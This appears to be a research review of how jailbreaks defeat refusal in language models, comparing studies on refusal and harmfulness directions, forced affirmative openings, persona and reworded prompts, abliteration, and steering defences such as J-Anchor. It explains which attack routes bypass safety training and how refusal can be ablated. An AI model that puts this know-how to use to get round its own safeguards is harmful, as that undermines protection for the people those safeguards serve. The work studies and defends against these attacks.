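| Prompt | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Harmful request with a persona for the model | High | Low |
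| Harmful request in milder wording | Below zero | High |
| Harmful request disguised as code | Low | Low |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |

The researchers conclude that jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's safety training, succeed by suppressing one or both directions before the reply begins. But loss of the refusal signal can't be the whole explanation, because the reworded requests succeeded with a high refusal reading. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this conclusion even less well, because the persona prompts and the reworded requests had moderate to high readings on both directions, and only the requests disguised as code looked harmless.

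The negative harmfulness reading for reworded requests appeared at nearly every layer of Llama and was strongest in the first few and the last few. In the first few layers, an activation still largely reflects the token at its own position, so part of the reading may come from how the reworded requests end rather than from the model representing them as safe.

Zhang and colleagues explain successful jailbreaks as something closer to competition between two concepts in the model. They randomly paired jailbreak prompts with plain harmful prompts, subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at the last token, and found the single direction that accounted for most of the differences. They scored every token in the vocabulary by how well it matched this direction. Tokens such as "sure" and "yes" often scored highly, and they named the direction the "jailbreak concept". They computed a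 "toxic concept" in the same way from harmful and harmless prompts, and found that models still recognised it in jailbreak prompts. In their account, the jailbreak concept overrides the toxic one.

But suppression should produce the same measurement. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last prompt token, and the two sets of prompts lead to different first words. A direction that separates the two sets should therefore favour "sure" over "sorry" whether the pull towards agreement has grown or the refusal signal has shrunk. The researchers' defence cut the average success rate of the attacks from 61% to 2%, but it doesn't show which change occurred either, because it strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept at the same time.

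Kwon adds that this account cannot explain forced openings, because they add nothing to the prompt, so there is no jailbreak concept at the prompt positions to override anything.

### Following refusal through a forced opening

In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) measured refusal and harmfulness at each token of a forced opening and in the text that followed. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 to translate a model's intermediate activations into words.

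A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how much each component of one vector changes when each component of another changes slightly. For layer ℓ, the lens uses the average

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)],

where h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at position t and h_final(t′) is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The average is over a large amount of ordinary text. Multiplying an intermediate activation by J_ℓ estimates its effect on the final vector, which the model's usual output step can then convert into scores for words. An older method, the logit lens, applies the output step directly to the intermediate activation, as if the later layers changed nothing.

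Yang and colleagues used the lens in reverse, to find directions that correspond to chosen words. One list contained refusal words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and the other contained harm words such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "unethical". The direction for a word w is

d_w = J_ℓᵀ(u_w − ū),

where u_w is the vector that the output step uses to score the word and ū is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Moving an activation along d_w should make the word more likely, now or later in the text. The directions for the refusal words overlap, so the researchers replaced them with a smaller set of perpendicular axes that kept at least 90% of their variation. These axes span the refusal subspace. For harmfulness they kept only the main axis.

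They turned the cosine similarity c between an activation and an axis into a standardised reading,

z = (c − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for 500 benign prompts and their replies. A reading of zero is the benign average, and a reading of 2 is two standard deviations above it. The researchers calculated separate values of μ and σ for response positions and for the template token that names the assistant, which comes just before the reply.

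The researchers also took readings at that template token in Qwen3.5-4B for attacks that change the prompt. They took the higher of the harmfulness and refusal readings and averaged it over three layers. The average was above 0.75 for 99 of 100 requests with an optimised suffix and for 89 of 100 requests that another model had reworded. The suffixes succeeded 32 times and the rewordings 58 times, so at least one of the two signals must have stayed high in at least 31 of the successful suffix attacks and 47 of the successful rewordings.

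The most detailed figures on forced openings come from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Yang and colleagues made the model begin its replies to 572 harmful requests with the same agreeing sentence. It went on to give harmful content in 383 cases and didn't in the other 189.

| Signal and outcome | Start of opening | End of opening | Average while generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmful reply | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
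| Refusal, no harmful reply | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness, harmful reply | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness, no harmful reply | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

The researchers call this pattern refusal-state erosion. As the opening goes on, the refusal signal falls towards the benign baseline, while harmfulness remains detectable. In these averages, the refusal signal was still 0.72 standard deviations above the baseline at the end of the opening, although the researchers describe it as having reached the baseline by then. It came close only in the text the model generated afterwards.

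The difference between the two signals also depends on where the measurement starts. In the cases that ended in harmful replies, refusal fell by 0.85 between the start and end of the opening, while harmfulness fell by only 0.25. But harmfulness had already dropped from 3.80 at the template token to 1.55 at the start of the opening. In the cases without a harmful reply, refusal and harmfulness fell by almost the same amount from the template token to the end of the opening (1.89 and 1.81). Some of the early drop may come from the change of baseline between the template token and the opening.

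A higher initial harmfulness reading did not make a harmful reply less likely. At the template token, harmfulness averaged 3.80 for the requests that later received harmful replies and 3.38 for the others.

### Does the signal fall, or do the words change?

Kwon found an even steeper fall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but also found a reason not to trust it. Kwon measured the projection of the activation onto the harm direction at the point where the model starts to generate, and compared harmful requests with no forced opening to harmful requests with three different forced openings.

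| Forced opening | Projection onto the harm direction |
|---|---|
| None | 2.80 |
| "Sure, here is" | 0.22 |
| "Sure, here is a poem about" | −0.11 |
| "Here's a fun fact:" | −0.82 |

Kwon concludes that the projection reflects the content of the token at the measured position. The drop from 2.80 to 0.22 looks as if agreement suppressed the refusal signal, but the largest drop followed an opening that contained no agreement and was unrelated to the request. Kwon uses these figures only as an illustration.

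This control means the size of the fall can't be used to measure how strongly agreement suppresses a signal, but it doesn't rule out suppression. The model rarely refused after any of the three openings, so low readings and missing refusals still occurred together. Stronger evidence against suppression would be an opening that lowered the reading just as much but left refusals in place. Kwon also measured harm, not refusal, using a probe fitted at the last prompt token. That token is part of the chat template and the same for every request, so the probe couldn't learn to ignore differences in a reply's wording.

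Yang and colleagues took their baseline from benign prompts with ordinary replies. They did not include a comparable control, and they report no readings for the agreeing sentence after a benign request or for an irrelevant sentence after a harmful one. A sentence that promises detailed instructions could score low on refusal words whatever the request, so some or all of the fall from 1.57 to 0.72 might come from the wording of the opening.

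The comparison between outcomes is more reliable. All 572 requests had the same opening, so its words cannot explain why the refusal signal ended at 0.72 in one group and 1.66 in the other. However, 0.59 of that 0.94 gap was already present at the start of the opening, apparently because the model began with a weaker refusal signal on some requests. The gap then widened, which fits suppression but also fits a simpler account in which a fixed opening prevents refusal more easily when the signal is weak to begin with.

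After the opening, the replies use different words again, and those that turn back into refusals contain the words the researchers used to build the refusal subspace. The gap between 0.23 and 1.58 during generation is therefore partly a result of whether the reply becomes a refusal, and can't by itself explain why it does.

### High refusal readings in replies that comply

Chua and colleagues measured response positions too, and their results seem to contradict refusal-state erosion. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and computed two new directions:

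harmfulness = harmful replies − benign replies,

refusal = refusals − harmful replies.

To obtain the harmful replies, they ablated the ordinary refusal direction while the model was generating.

In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, replies to the persona prompts and the reworded requests had high readings on both new directions, even though the model was complying. The researchers infer that the refusal signal returns during the reply but too late to change it. If so, these attacks seem to work through competition or bypass, not by keeping the signal low throughout the reply. Replies to the requests disguised as code had weaker readings, and their refusal readings were negative in Llama's late layers.

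The experiment used no forced openings, so it doesn't directly test what an affirmative opening does. It also didn't control for the words at each position. The researchers' example of a harmful reply starts with "Sure, here is", and their example refusal starts with "I cannot", so the response-side refusal direction must reflect wording to some extent. But if it reflected only wording, complying replies should have had low refusal readings, and theirs were high.

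The high readings have two other possible explanations. The researchers took each prompt type's reading at the token where it peaked, which favours high values. The refusal reading may also partly measure harmfulness. At layer 27 of Qwen, the response-side directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.27 in Llama.

The two studies also used different measures of refusal. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly an activation favours a list of refusal words, while Chua and colleagues compared the average activations of whole passages. Even within the second study, the refusal direction in the reply differed from the one in the prompt, with a cosine similarity in Qwen of only 0.10 at layer 12 and 0.30 at layer 27. One measure can therefore be low while another is high, and both can be correct.

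### What happens when researchers raise the signal

Yang and colleagues also tested whether raising the refusal signal stops harmful replies. Their method, J-Anchor, first reads both signals at the template token before the reply. If neither is high enough, it does nothing. Otherwise it sets a target for each refusal axis,

target = ρ × max(refusal reading, harmfulness reading),

with ρ set to 2 or 3 depending on the model. At every forced token, it raises any axis that is below its target. It continues during generation whenever an axis falls below its original reading. These changes apply to the layers between 40% and 85% of the way through the model.

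The researchers call this restoration, but the targets are much higher than the original signal. In Llama, with a harmfulness reading of 3.80 and ρ = 3, the target is at least 11.4. Before the opening, the refusal reading averaged 3.55 in the cases without a harmful reply. So the experiment tests whether a very strong refusal signal can stop a harmful reply, not whether returning the signal to its original level would be enough.

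The table shows the percentage of harmful replies on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. In each cell, the first figure is for the short agreeing sentence and the second is for a forced opening of 500 tokens from a harmful answer.

| Model | No intervention | Random directions | Refusal words, logit lens | Difference between averages | Refusal words, Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
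| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2 / 90.4 | 49.5 / 80.5 | 25.2 / 79.9 | 1.3 / 4.5 | 1.0 / 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7 / 92.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 1.9 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 1.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3 / 91.7 | 45.4 / 59.1 | 8.3 / 31.9 | 1.0 / 3.2 | 0.3 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7 / 90.7 | 34.5 / 53.0 | 4.8 / 13.7 | 4.8 / 17.9 | 3.8 / 11.5 |

J-Anchor nearly eliminated harmful replies to the short opening in all four models. In Gemma, however, random directions did almost as well, so that result is weak evidence about refusal. Pushing the activations in any direction may have been enough to stop the harmful text. The classifier also checked only for harmful content, so an irrelevant or broken reply would have counted as a success.

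In the other three models, the refusal subspace clearly worked better than random directions. The researchers describe the random changes as matched in size, but they applied the same rule to each direction rather than a change of fixed size, and the rule's effect depends on the readings along that direction. If the random changes were smaller, the comparison would overstate how much the choice of direction matters.

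After the long opening, changing the refusal signal only at the forced positions left 18.2% harmful replies in Qwen3.5-4B and 12.8% in Llama. Changing it only at the generated positions left 4.8% and 6.4%. Raising the signal late was therefore more effective than maintaining it through the opening, which would be surprising if reading the forced words did permanent damage.

Another variant left harmfulness out and based the target only on the refusal reading before the opening. Harmful replies after the long opening rose to 20.8% in Qwen3.5-4B and 44.4% in Llama, so even a multiple of the original refusal signal often failed to prevent them. Much of the method's success came from adding refusal in proportion to how strongly the model represented the request as harmful, a connection the researchers supplied.

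When there was no forced opening, the method had little effect on how often models refused safe requests. On the safe half of XSTest, refusals stayed at 7.6% in Llama and rose from 12% to 16% in Gemma. The method was this selective partly because of the initial check. Without the check, Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%, so a push of this size also disrupts abilities unrelated to refusal.

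### What a lens built from refusal words can prove

A Jacobian lens reading estimates how much an activation favours certain words, now or later in the output. When the refusal reading falls, the model has probably become less likely to produce words such as "sorry" and "cannot". But any forced opening that works makes those words less likely, whatever the mechanism. The reading could fall because the opening weakened the refusal signal, or because a stronger tendency to continue had already outweighed that signal.

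In the toy calculation, m = g·s − p, suppression is a fall in the signal s. A measurement based on refusal words may be closer to the margin m, which also falls when p rises or g drops. Layer 19 is a little over halfway through Llama's 32 layers, so some of the competition between refusing and continuing could already be settled by then. To distinguish a fall in s from a rise in p or a drop in g, researchers would need to measure s without relying on the words the model is about to produce.

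The intervention has a similar limitation. Raising s restores refusal under both suppression and competition. Raising the scores of refusal words could work even under bypass, because it may push the model towards saying "sorry" without using its usual route from signal to refusal. The variant based on a difference between averages worked nearly as well in most of the tests, and its direction came from activations on harmful and benign prompts, with no word list or replies. This counts against a complete bypass, although the researchers tuned the variant's strength on the attacks with the short opening.

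Adding the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues at a single layer, at half its usual strength, reduced harmful replies after the short affirmative opening from 67.7% to 5.8% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 65.2% to 42.8% in Llama. In Gemma, the same vector made the model refuse 80% of safe XSTest requests when it wrote its own first words, yet harmful replies after the affirmative opening rose slightly, from 82.7% to 85.6%.

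## What brings refusal back once a reply has begun with agreement?

Yang and colleagues pushed the refusal signal so far above its normal level that their success is weak evidence about what an affirmative opening changes inside a model. Kwon's July 2026 experiments were narrower. Each changed one thing at the response positions, and most included a control that disturbed the model about as much. Most of the work used Qwen2.5-1.5B, with repeats in Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

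### Complying with requests the model reads as harmful

Kwon used a harm probe at the last prompt token to test whether an affirmative opening works by making a request seem harmless. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 97 of 100 harmful requests after the opening. Those 97 had an average probe score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for refused harmful requests and 0.055 for harmless ones. The harmful requests that three other small models complied with scored between 0.91 and 0.98.

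This result is less surprising than it looks, because the two groups contained much the same requests, and causal attention gives each request exactly the same score with and without the opening. The model refused hardly any requests after the opening, so the refused group had to come from runs without it. The figures show that the model had represented these requests as harmful before it answered them, but not what happened at the response positions.

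A detector that reads the prompt positions is equally accurate with and without a forced opening, but its accuracy depends on which requests it is tested on. Kwon's probe caught every harmful request in this test but missed many unsafe questions from XSTest. Training it on a second source of harmful requests raised its average score on those questions from 0.49 to 0.89, but also raised false alarms on XSTest's safe questions from 12% to 64%.

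The strength of the harm reading mattered more when the opening was weaker. In Kwon's 70 runs with an opening that only acknowledged the request, the harm reading predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.63 in layer 12 and 0.72 in the best layer. Request length and the number of alarming words predicted refusal no better than chance. This suggests that a stronger harm reading can lead the model to refuse when its tendency to answer is moderate. However, the sample is small, and Kwon did not hold the topic, severity or formality of the requests fixed.

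### Adding harm back into the reply

If the model's harmfulness signal is intact at the prompt but doesn't affect the reply, adding it at the response positions might restore refusal. In layer 12, adding the harmfulness direction there restored refusal on 48% of harmful requests, against an average of 14% for random vectors. In layer 8, the figures were 33% and 16%. Kwon then repeated the layer 12 test, computing the direction from 200 requests and testing it on 100 others. The harmfulness direction restored refusal on 42% of these, and random vectors on 13%. The direction therefore has an effect beyond that of random disturbance, although random vectors restored refusal roughly a third to a half as often.

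Kwon discarded the more dramatic result of replacing the whole activation, because an average from harmless requests restored refusal just as well.

Kwon also varied where the harmfulness direction was applied. The 22-token window covered the four forced tokens and the 18 that the model generated next.

| Positions changed | Strength | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% |
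| Whole window | 1 | 41% |
| First half | 1 | 42% |
| Second half | 2 | 6% |
| Start of generation only | 1 | 9% |
| Whole window | 0.5 | 0% |

Adding the direction in the first half of the window restored as many refusals as adding it throughout, and in a later check the first third was enough. The direction had to be added at the forced words. Adding it only to the generated tokens restored refusal in at most 3% of cases. Later tokens attend to the forced words, so changing the activations at those words changes the information that the rest of the reply draws from them.

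The weak result for the second half is harder to interpret because by then the model has already written seven tokens of an answer and has only 11 left in which it could refuse. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 512 new tokens and made a much stronger change. They found that correcting only the generated tokens worked better than correcting only the forced ones. So Kwon's finding that late positions hardly matter may hold only for moderate changes and very short replies.

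The same push restored 86% of refusals after a one-word opening, but only 6% to 12% after a long one that promised detailed instructions. It was also less effective when the software picked words at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, with restored refusals falling from 50% to 21%.

The positions at which Kwon added the direction also affected how often the model refused harmless requests. When Kwon added it only at the response positions, the model refused 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. Adding it at every position raised these figures to 58% and 40%, presumably because this also changed how the model processed the harmless prompts. At the response positions, using 1.5 times the original strength raised refusals to 74% of harmful requests and 28% of harmless ones, and doubling the strength made the text incoherent.

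### Transplanting the state of a refusing model

A single direction may capture only part of what differs between a refusing model and a complying one. Kwon therefore averaged the activations over the first half of the generated reply in two conditions and took the difference:

d = average without the opening − average with the opening.

The affirmative opening changed the model's response from refusal to compliance. Kwon computed d from 260 harmful requests and added it to the first half of the replies to 100 others, each beginning with that opening. The model refused 74% of them. The refusal rate was 78% when d was added throughout the reply, 13% when it was added only at the start of generation, and 0% with a random vector of the same length. In Phi-3-mini, adding d to the first half gave a refusal rate of 69%, compared with 2% for a random vector.

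The random vector is a weak control because it cannot rule out that d works simply by making refusal words more likely. The averages behind d come from different texts, one mostly apologies and the other mostly answers, so d must partly reflect the difference in wording. However, adding d after the same opening raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%, while refusals of harmful ones rose to 75%. This counts against the wording explanation because the effect of d depends on the request, which the response positions can still access through attention. A vector from refusals with other causes, such as a missing ability, would test the role of wording more directly, but Kwon did not try one.

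Even if d contains more than wording, it both adds what was present during refusal and subtracts what was present during compliance. It could therefore work by strengthening the refusal signal, weakening the tendency to answer, or both.

### Cutting the reply off from its opening

The attention experiment asks whether the opening keeps its influence because later tokens continue to read it. An attention head gives position j the weight

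wⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ),

where aⱼ is the head's score for that position. Kwon added ln(1 − λ) to the scores of the forced words, which multiplies their exp(aⱼ) by 1 − λ. With λ = 1, the head can no longer read those words at all, and its other weights grow so that they again add up to one. The cut applied to every head in every layer, for the first nine generated tokens.

The forced words received only about 8% of the attention on average. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other tokens in the prompt. Cutting attention to the forced words cannot change the first generated token, because the model computes that token's logits at the last forced position. The experiment therefore tests how the opening's influence on the reply persists, not how it starts.

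Before running the experiment, Kwon wrote down the hypothesis, the conditions and the result that would refute the hypothesis. The table gives percentages of harmful requests.

| Model | Measure | No cut | Early cut | Late cut | Control cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | Refusals | 3 | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | Harmful content | 51 | 18 | 53 | 50 |
| Phi-3-mini, chat | Refusals | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
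| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | Harmful content | 64 | 25 | 61 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | Harmful content | 68 | 30 | 68 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | Refusals | 24 | 20 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | Harmful content | 16 | 0 | 4 | 23 |

In the two small chat models, the early cut restored about a quarter of refusals, while the control cut restored none. Halving the attention to the opening instead of removing it had no effect. On harmless requests, the early cut in Qwen2.5-1.5B produced one refusal in 24.

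When Kwon extended the cut to the whole reply in Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmful content fell from 51% to 3%, but refusals rose only from 3% to 29%. Many replies therefore lost their harmful instructions without becoming refusals. The content measure detects instructions but misses some harmful prose, so it understates how much harmful text the model writes.

### What the base model shows

The results from the chat models fit two explanations. Reading the opening might suppress a refusal mechanism that safety training created, and the cut would then release it. Or the opening might influence the reply just as any earlier text would. Without it, the model would stop following the opening and revert to what it tends to write, which in a chat model is often a refusal.

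The cut lowered harmful content from 64% to 25% in the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, while the control cut left it at 64%. If the opening worked only by suppressing safety training, the cut should have made no difference in this model, which has had none. Kwon concludes that the opening acts mainly through ordinary conditioning on earlier text.

The base models are an imperfect control because they sometimes refuse too. Herring and colleagues counted refusals by keyword and found that the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 5% of harmful requests and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B refused 20%. A 5% refusal rate is too low to explain a 39-point drop in harmful content, so the result for the smaller model holds. But it shows only that ordinary conditioning exists and is strong. In a chat model, the opening could also suppress refusal.

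Kwon looked for such an additional effect in the probabilities of individual words. The measure was

concentration = gain in probability of refusal words / loss in probability of the complying word.

For each percentage point of probability the complying word lost, refusal words gained 0.24 points in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model, an eightfold difference. The absolute gains differ less, because refusal words gained about 1.3 points in the chat model, where the complying word lost 5.6, and about 0.5 in the base model, where it lost 17. Safety training does seem to have added a tendency to refuse that appears when the opening has less influence. Kwon notes that this tendency could be a suppressed mechanism returning or just the chat model's usual fallback.

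MLPs could also carry the opening's influence. Kwon recorded the inputs the MLPs would receive if the early response positions could not attend to the opening, then fed them those inputs in an otherwise unchanged run. The complying word lost 21 points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 under a control. Refusal words gained only 0.26 points in the chat model. The MLPs therefore pass on much of the opening's general influence, but changing their inputs alone doesn't restore the additional pull towards refusal. This is compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that MLPs turn signs of harm into refusal words, because Kwon's patch changed only what the MLPs received from the opening.

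### No single direction for the decision

Kwon searched all layers and the first four generated positions for a single direction that separates refusal from compliance after the weaker opening. The best direction had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with about 0.85 for a probe that used the whole activation. Both figures are the best of many attempts on 70 requests, and the 95% confidence interval for the full probe's advantage is 0.05 to 0.33.

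The full probe also did better than the single direction in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but in SmolLM2-1.7B the single direction did slightly better (0.83 against 0.81). Adding the direction that Kwon found in Qwen2.5-1.5B restored at most 7% of refusals. That direction came from replies with the weaker affirmative opening, but the test used the strong one, so the test may have missed a direction that matters only after strong agreement.

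Kwon concludes that refusal is "not selectively ablatable", meaning that disabling a small part of the model cannot remove it without damaging other behaviour. Neither zeroing each of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 336 attention heads in turn nor removing all attention from a middle layer reduced refusals. Removing attention from the first layer stopped refusals, but only because the output became gibberish. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, only the first layer had a substantial effect, lowering refusals from 100% to 69% on 16 requests.

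Kwon does not report the standard test, ablating the refusal direction in every layer, in the paper or its appendices, and acknowledges not testing interventions on MLP neurons. Other researchers have reduced refusals in the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with both interventions. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), removing the refusal direction lowered the model's refusal rate to 13.63% and left its text coherent. Herring and colleagues lowered the rate from 93% to 12% by switching off 0.1% of the MLP neurons.

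So the negative result applies to individual heads and attention layers, not to refusal in general, as expected if many components build up the refusal signal together. The choice of direction still matters. Wollschläger and colleagues found that most candidate directions computed from averages in Qwen2.5 models had large side effects. Results also vary between model families. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablating one direction lowered refusals from 100% to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model.

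None of these successful ablations used a forced opening. They show that a single direction can control refusal when the model writes its own first words, so they don't conflict with finding no such direction after a forced opening.

### Suppression, competition or bypass?

Kwon's best evidence is about p, the pull towards answering in the toy calculation m = g·s − p. The opening also pulls the base model towards harmful content, so part of the pull exists without safety training. In the chat model, the same addition of harm restored most refusals after a one-word opening but few after a long, committed one. This is expected if the pull competes with the refusal signal s, because a larger p requires a larger increase in s.

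Suppression is harder to rule out. If the opening lowers the refusal signal s at the response positions, it probably does so through attention, so cutting attention would remove both the suppression and the pull toward answering. Adding harm or transplanting the refusing state would also restore refusal whether the opening had weakened the signal or the pull had outweighed it.

Replies that begin with agreement probably don't bypass the refusal signal completely, since changes at the response positions can restore refusal. A partial bypass would explain why so many replies lost their harmful instructions without becoming refusals. If the pull toward answering had only been overriding an intact signal, removing the pull should have restored refusal more often. The signal may be weak or little used at many response positions, and adding the harmfulness direction may have helped by supplying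 something those positions had not received from the prompt. The cut also leaves the first generated word in place, and that word alone may keep the model answering.

The experiments best fit an account in which the model's ordinary tendency to continue the text competes with a refusal signal that has limited influence once the reply is under way. They give less support to Kwon's broader description of refusal as a computation at the response positions. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports that interventions triggered refusal most strongly in the middle layers, at the tokens just after the harmful word in the request, and less strongly at later positions. Kwon found where a forced opening can be resisted, but the model may compute whether to refuse somewhere else.

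### How far the results extend

The full set of experiments covers only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and the attention results were different in the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. In that model, the early cut removed the remaining harmful content but did not restore refusal, which went from 24% to 20%. The late cut also lowered harmful content, from 16% to 4%, although it had no effect in the smaller models. The opening still matters at this size, but there is weaker evidence that its influence depends on the first few generated tokens. Kwon takes the failure to restore refusal as a sign that the fallback differs between models.

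Kwon counted refusals by matching replies against a fixed list of phrases. With the harmfulness direction added, many unmatched replies were harmless evasions, so the 48% figure understates how often the model avoided giving harmful help. Phrase matching can also overcount refusals. When Herring and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-1.5B at full strength, their keyword classifier counted all of its replies as refusals, including garbled text. Kwon checked for repeated words and found few, which makes overcounting from garbled text less likely here, though fluent nonsense would pass that check.

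No other group appears to have repeated these experiments. The closest independent evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who studied four other models and found that random directions worked much less well than refusal directions in three of them. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a different setting, where a prompt questions a proposition and may later reaffirm it. Questioning lowered the refusal reading in 99 of 105 cases. In 13 selected cases, pushing along the refusal direction restored refusal in 11, while a random push of the same size restored it in one.

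## Do separate attention heads push towards answering and refusing?

If a tendency to answer competes with refusal, some attention heads might push towards answering and others towards refusing. Kwon switched off each head of Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn and found that refusal didn't depend on any single one, but the prompts were plain harmful requests with nothing added to favour an answer. Two other groups looked for opposing heads using prompts that do favour an answer. Deng and colleagues prompted a model to continue a text, and Epifantsev and colleagues required a single-letter answer.

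### Heads that help or hinder a harmful continuation

Deng and colleagues paired each harmful request with the same short cue to continue. The models usually refused when the cue was part of the user's turn. When it came after the marker that ends the user's turn, it worked like a forced opening to the model's reply, and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 16% of the requests in AdvBench, 26% in JailbreakBench and 58% in MaliciousInstruct. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, so a reply still counted as harmful even if the model would have refused later.

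To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching and scored each head by

Δ = D(P_refuse ‖ P_comply) − D(P_refuse ‖ P_patched),

where D is the KL divergence. P_refuse and P_comply are the model's output probabilities on the two versions of the prompt, and P_patched is the result of copying one head's activation from one run into the other. The researchers write that they copied from the complying run into the refusing run. But a head with no influence would then leave the output at P_refuse, which makes the second term zero and gives that head the highest possible score. The formula makes sense only if the copying went the other way, so that a head scores highly when its activation moves a complying model back towards refusal. The results fit this second reading. Most heads scored close to zero, and a few stood out, mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27.

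The score can also reflect differences unrelated to safety. The next token continues a sentence when the cue comes last, but starts a reply when the cue is in the user's turn. A head that responds only to this difference could score highly. The researchers therefore zeroed each of the ten top-scoring heads and counted harmful replies. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it made harmful replies more common, and a continuation head if zeroing it made them rarer.

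The table shows the percentage of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's replies that were harmful when the researchers removed three heads of one kind or multiplied their output by five.

| Requests | No change | Safety heads removed | Safety heads × 5 | Continuation heads removed | Continuation heads × 5 | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 34.0 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 64.2 | 15.6 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 63.0 | 25.0 |
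| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 75.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 |

The two kinds of head clearly have opposite effects, and random heads have little effect. The largest effects come from amplifying heads, which pushes activations well outside their normal range, so removing heads is a better guide to what they normally contribute. Without the three continuation heads, the model still gave harmful replies to 11.2% of AdvBench requests, so these heads account for only a modest part of its tendency to answer.

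In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, amplifying safety heads also reduced harmful replies, and amplifying continuation heads increased them. The clearest figures come from a steering method that uses both kinds. It runs the model normally, with amplified safety heads, and with amplified continuation heads, then combines the logits:

z = z_base + α(z_safety − z_continuation).

In Qwen this lowered harmful replies from 36% to 9% on JailbreakBench and from 68% to 7% on MaliciousInstruct. With random heads in both roles, the rates were 30% and 67%. The choice of heads therefore matters in both models. However, the subtraction cancels any effect that amplification has in both runs, so this control cannot measure how disruptive amplification is by itself. Steering also lowered Qwen's score on an instruction-following test by 10.9 points, but random heads lowered it by 7.4, so most of that drop may not be specific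 to the chosen heads.

These tests show that removing a "continuation head" makes harmful replies to this kind of prompt rarer. They don't show that such heads provide a general drive to continue text, as the name suggests. If the heads did, removing them should also make the model worse at continuing harmless text, but the researchers report no such test. They also didn't measure the refusal direction, so the heads might add to the pull towards answering or lower the refusal signal.

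### Recognising harm or carrying out refusal

Deng and colleagues also tested what the safety heads do, using a version of Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task. The models had to answer "Yes" if a request was illegal or harmful and "No" otherwise. The table shows how often the models called AdvBench requests harmful as the researchers changed the strength of the safety heads.

| Strength of safety heads | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
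|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 51.5% | 97.1% |
| 1 (normal) | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 57.1% |
| 5 | 96.2% | 44.6% |

The researchers conclude that the safety heads in LLaMA mainly help it recognise harm, while those in Qwen carry out refusal. The evidence for LLaMA is good. Removing the heads made the model miss almost half of the harmful requests. The heads also don't simply favour the word "Yes", because the model called only 2% of harmless requests harmful even when the heads were amplified to five times their normal strength.

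Removing these heads from Qwen showed that it does not need them to recognise harmful requests. The claim that they carry out refusal is based on the drop at high strengths, where the model increasingly answered "No" when asked whether harmful requests were harmful. Adding the refusal direction had the same effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. But the drop is large only when the heads are amplified to four or five times normal strength, and a badly disturbed model might also answer "No". Amplifying random heads by the same amount would test this, but the researchers report no such comparison for this task.

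If the conclusion is right, the term "safety heads" covers heads with two different functions. Strengthening them in LLaMA makes the model represent a request as more harmful, which raises the refusal signal. In Qwen, it strengthens the refusal signal itself or something after it.

### What a demand for a letter changes

Epifantsev and colleagues studied the format prior using hazardous questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often refuses in open form but answers when it has to give a letter. They asked the model each of 3,668 open questions ten times, and it refused in about 10% of the runs. For most analyses, they used the questions it refused at least six times out of ten. Qwen3-8B refused in only about 1% of its runs, so its results are based on a few dozen questions.

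A multiple-choice prompt differs from an open question in more than one way, and the researchers separated these differences. They took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice, and kept the answer options in the prompt throughout. They used the probability that the reply would start with "I" as a sign of refusal. The model started 99.5% of its refusals to open questions with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies.

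With only the question and its options, this probability was about 0.5. It remained between 0.34 and 0.52 when the prompt also said that the task was multiple choice. When the prompt demanded a bare letter, it fell to about 0.05, and the probability of the correct letter rose to about 0.75. Three wordings of the demand gave similar results, and Qwen3-8B also committed to a letter only when the prompt demanded one. The format instruction, rather than the options alone, therefore explains the loss of refusal.

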